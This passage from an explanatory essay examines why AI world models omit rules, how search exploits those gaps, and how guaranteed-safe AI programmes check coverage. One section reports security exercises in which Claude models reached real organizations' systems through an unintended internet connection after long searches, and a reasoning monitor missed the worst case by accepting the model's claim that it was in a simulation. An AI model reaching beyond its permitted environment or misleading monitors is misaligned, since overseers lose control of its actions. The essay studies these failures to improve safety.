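A proof can help people find errors because it shows which rules it depends on, and so which ones to check. When Pan and colleagues planted a faulty rule in a model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found a move that exposed it in 16 of 42 runs without a list of the rules that the proof used, and in 29 of 42 with one. However, such a list can't include a rule that nobody has written down.

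The researchers checked the proofs against every relevant move in the game's own program to see which held for the real game. Five of the six did, some after the corrections. It was enough for the rules to reproduce the most efficient wins, even if they left out other moves. A safety model could similarly leave out much of the world if it included every route to harm, but few real environments come with a program that lists all the routes.

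### A rule that examples did not teach

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies game models that language models write as code. A planner, a program that searches for good moves, uses the code to predict the result of each move. Developers typically accept the code if it correctly predicts the result of every move in a sample of random games.

Aguilar Martín added a rule to a chess-like game on a five-by-five board: if neither side has won after 100 turns, the player with more pieces wins, instead of the game ending in a draw. The rule decided about 2.5% of random games but around half of games between competent planners. A model without this rule could pass the test on random games, and it agreed with the real game in at least 98% of the positions its planner examined. Yet a planner that used the incomplete rules scored 40% against one with the full rules,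 compared with about 50% when both had the full rules.

If a rule matters in a fraction *r* of cases, the probability that *N* independent samples all miss it is:

(1 − *r*)ᴺ

Each sample misses the rule with probability 1 − *r*, so the formula multiplies that number by itself *N* times.

| Fraction of cases, *r* | Samples, *N* | Chance of missing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0253 (the added rule) | 40 | 36% |
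| 0.001 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.7% |

This is the *q* in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation when the search consists of random samples. The formula assumes that any sample in which the rule matters would show that it is missing.

Developers do not know *r* for an omission they have not found, but a related result gives an upper limit. If they finish a model before drawing *N* samples and it passes them all, they can be 95% confident that its errors affect at most about 3/*N* of such cases. For 5,000 samples, that limit is 0.06%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million samples.

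When the samples miss a rule, no learner can recover it from them, because world models with and without the rule make the same predictions about every sampled move. Aguilar Martín also found that language models failed to learn the rule when the samples did contain it. Two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received example games and a description of the game that omitted the rule. They wrote 120 programs, correcting them against fresh games, and all 120 lacked the rule. Giving the language models 54 example moves that demonstrated the rule did not help either.

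Aguilar Martín then discovered that, because of a flaw in the experiment, the error messages had never shown the models the correct outcome. With that fixed, the models still left out the rule in all 12 new runs, although in nine of them they corrected almost everything else. When the description stated the rule, the models coded it correctly the first time.

This is good evidence that developers should not rely on examples to fill gaps in a description. The experiment tested only one rule and one family of models, so it does not show that AI systems can't infer missing rules. Later the same year, Pan and colleagues' system did recover missing rules, using a newer language model that could run its own experiments.

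### What optimization changes

The fraction *r* depends on who chooses the actions. In the chess-like game, 40 random games had a 36% chance of missing the added rule. If the rule decides half of the games between competent planners, 40 of those games would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of missing it.

Aguilar Martín built another game to show how extreme the difference can be. Its players must infer hidden information, which the model did incorrectly in positions that random play almost never reaches. A test made 8,156 comparisons over 2,000 random games and found no errors, but a planner that used the model lost every game. Replacing one random game in the test with a game played by a competent planner exposed the error.

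A competent player may reach a rare situation simply because good strategy leads there. Optimization can also steer an AI system toward its world model's mistakes. Suppose the true scores of possible actions are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The world model predicts them exactly, except that for one action in 1,000 it leaves out a drawback and predicts a score 20 points too high. The AI system considers a random sample of actions and picks the one with the highest predicted score.

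| Actions considered | Chance that the omission affects the chosen action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

Every predicted score above 100 is a mistake, and a longer search is more likely to find one. If the omitted cost were a danger, a safety proof in the same world model would not rule out the action, because the action is safe in that model. But the search tends to select these actions only because the omission raises their predicted scores. If the omission left the scores unchanged, the chance of selecting one would stay at 0.1% however many actions the system considered.

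Experiments with learned world models show the same effect. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) finds that searching more helps while a model's errors are small. Once the errors grow, the planner picks the actions that the model overrates most, and a larger search makes this worse. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model". *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved, even though the model's confidence had risen.

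Some models are especially likely to have such gaps because their developers train them to predict only what matters for a task. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that these models may omit facts that safety depends on. For example, two situations could offer the same reward even though an action is safe in only one of them.

A world model's safety verdicts may be stable on ordinary actions but not on those selected by a search. If engineers enlarge the model and compare its verdicts on random or previously recorded actions, the verdicts may stop changing only because those actions rarely involve what the model omits. Engineers should rerun the search after each enlargement and check the actions it now selects, preferably in the real environment or a trusted copy of it. Checking them only in the same model would repeat its mistakes.

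An over-approximation limits this problem because its proof holds for every action the system is allowed to choose and every value in the set. Even a very thorough search can't find a violation inside the set, though it could still find one that depends on an influence outside it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes a related defense called MOReL, which changes the model so that any highly uncertain step leads to a dead end. This gives the planner a reason to avoid such steps, but it works only if the system can tell where its model is uncertain.

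### Security tests that were connected to the internet

In the 2026 security tests in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems, the omitted factor was an internet connection left open by mistake. Anthropic later found a fourth such incident and examined the models' behavior in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The same outside partner built all the exercises involved. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

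Nobody had written a safety proof for these tests. A proof that assumed isolation would have reached the same conclusion even with more detail about the simulated computers, because the connection it left out led outside them.

The models also searched hard for a way to retrieve a hidden piece of information, working for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run. Anthropic's earlier tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no intended solution within its permitted scope. Such an exercise gives a persistent model a reason to look beyond the environment the exercise's designers intended.

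An over-approximation could have let the internet connection be either open or closed. The engineers would then have been unable to prove that the models could not reach outside systems. This failure would have shown that the safety argument depended on isolation, and they could have checked the isolation directly by trying to connect to the internet from inside the environment.

The case also shows that a monitor can share a false assumption with the system it watches. Anthropic later tested some newer monitors on the incidents. One type, which reads a model's stated reasoning, missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

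### How guaranteed-safety programs would check coverage

The British program Safeguarded AI plans to look for omissions before and after a system goes into use. In its 2026 plan, Ammann proposes tools to help people audit specifications and assumptions by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Once the system is running, a monitor would check whether new observations are consistent with the world model. For complex scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests that researchers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness, which is a weaker standard because a consistent model can still leave something out.

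Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest testing whether a machine-learned world model gives enough probability to models that scientists have already proposed. This test could catch the omission of a known theory, but not of an influence that no scientist has considered.

If the monitor finds a mismatch, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes switching to a more cautious backup system. In the tank example, the engineers' proof for *W* = 0.5 shows that the level stays at or below 7.0 m. If the gate, the rain and the canal together add 1.0 m an hour, a tank that starts at 6 m reaches 7.5 m after one hour, and the monitor raises an alarm. The operators then have five hours before the tank overflows. If these omitted influences add 3.5 m an hour instead, the tank overflows in the first hour. The AI system has already opened the outlet, so the backup must also be able to do something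 else, such as closing off the river.

Developers could also prove safety for a short period and require a new proof before the system continues. This makes wider sets usable, because the engineers can prove five hours of safety for *W* = 1.0 but not permanent safety. In a related design, they would prove only that the backup could still return the system to safety if it took over.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the approach, replied that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be "entirely pointless" if developers really had a guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but one that holds only if the set is wide enough still needs a monitor to check that condition. The objection still matters, because the real system's safety then depends partly on how quickly the monitor and backup work, which the original proof does not establish.

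Hatfield-Dodds also considers it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and narrow enough to prove anything useful. A proof that an AI system won't manipulate people would seem to require over-approximating human psychology, and another critic asked how anyone could do that. Ammann replied that the approach suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and is not promising for making chatbots safe. The tank shows that useful over-approximations exist for simple systems, so the disagreement is mainly about how far they can extend.

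Evidence on that question may come mostly from software for now. The £59 million program that Ammann directs shifted its focus in 2026 to general verification tools and cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. It has dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical equipment, though the first round will continue. Engineers can inspect the code they want to verify, so its behavior is easier to model than that of a river or a crowd, but they must still decide how much of the hardware and the network to include in the model.
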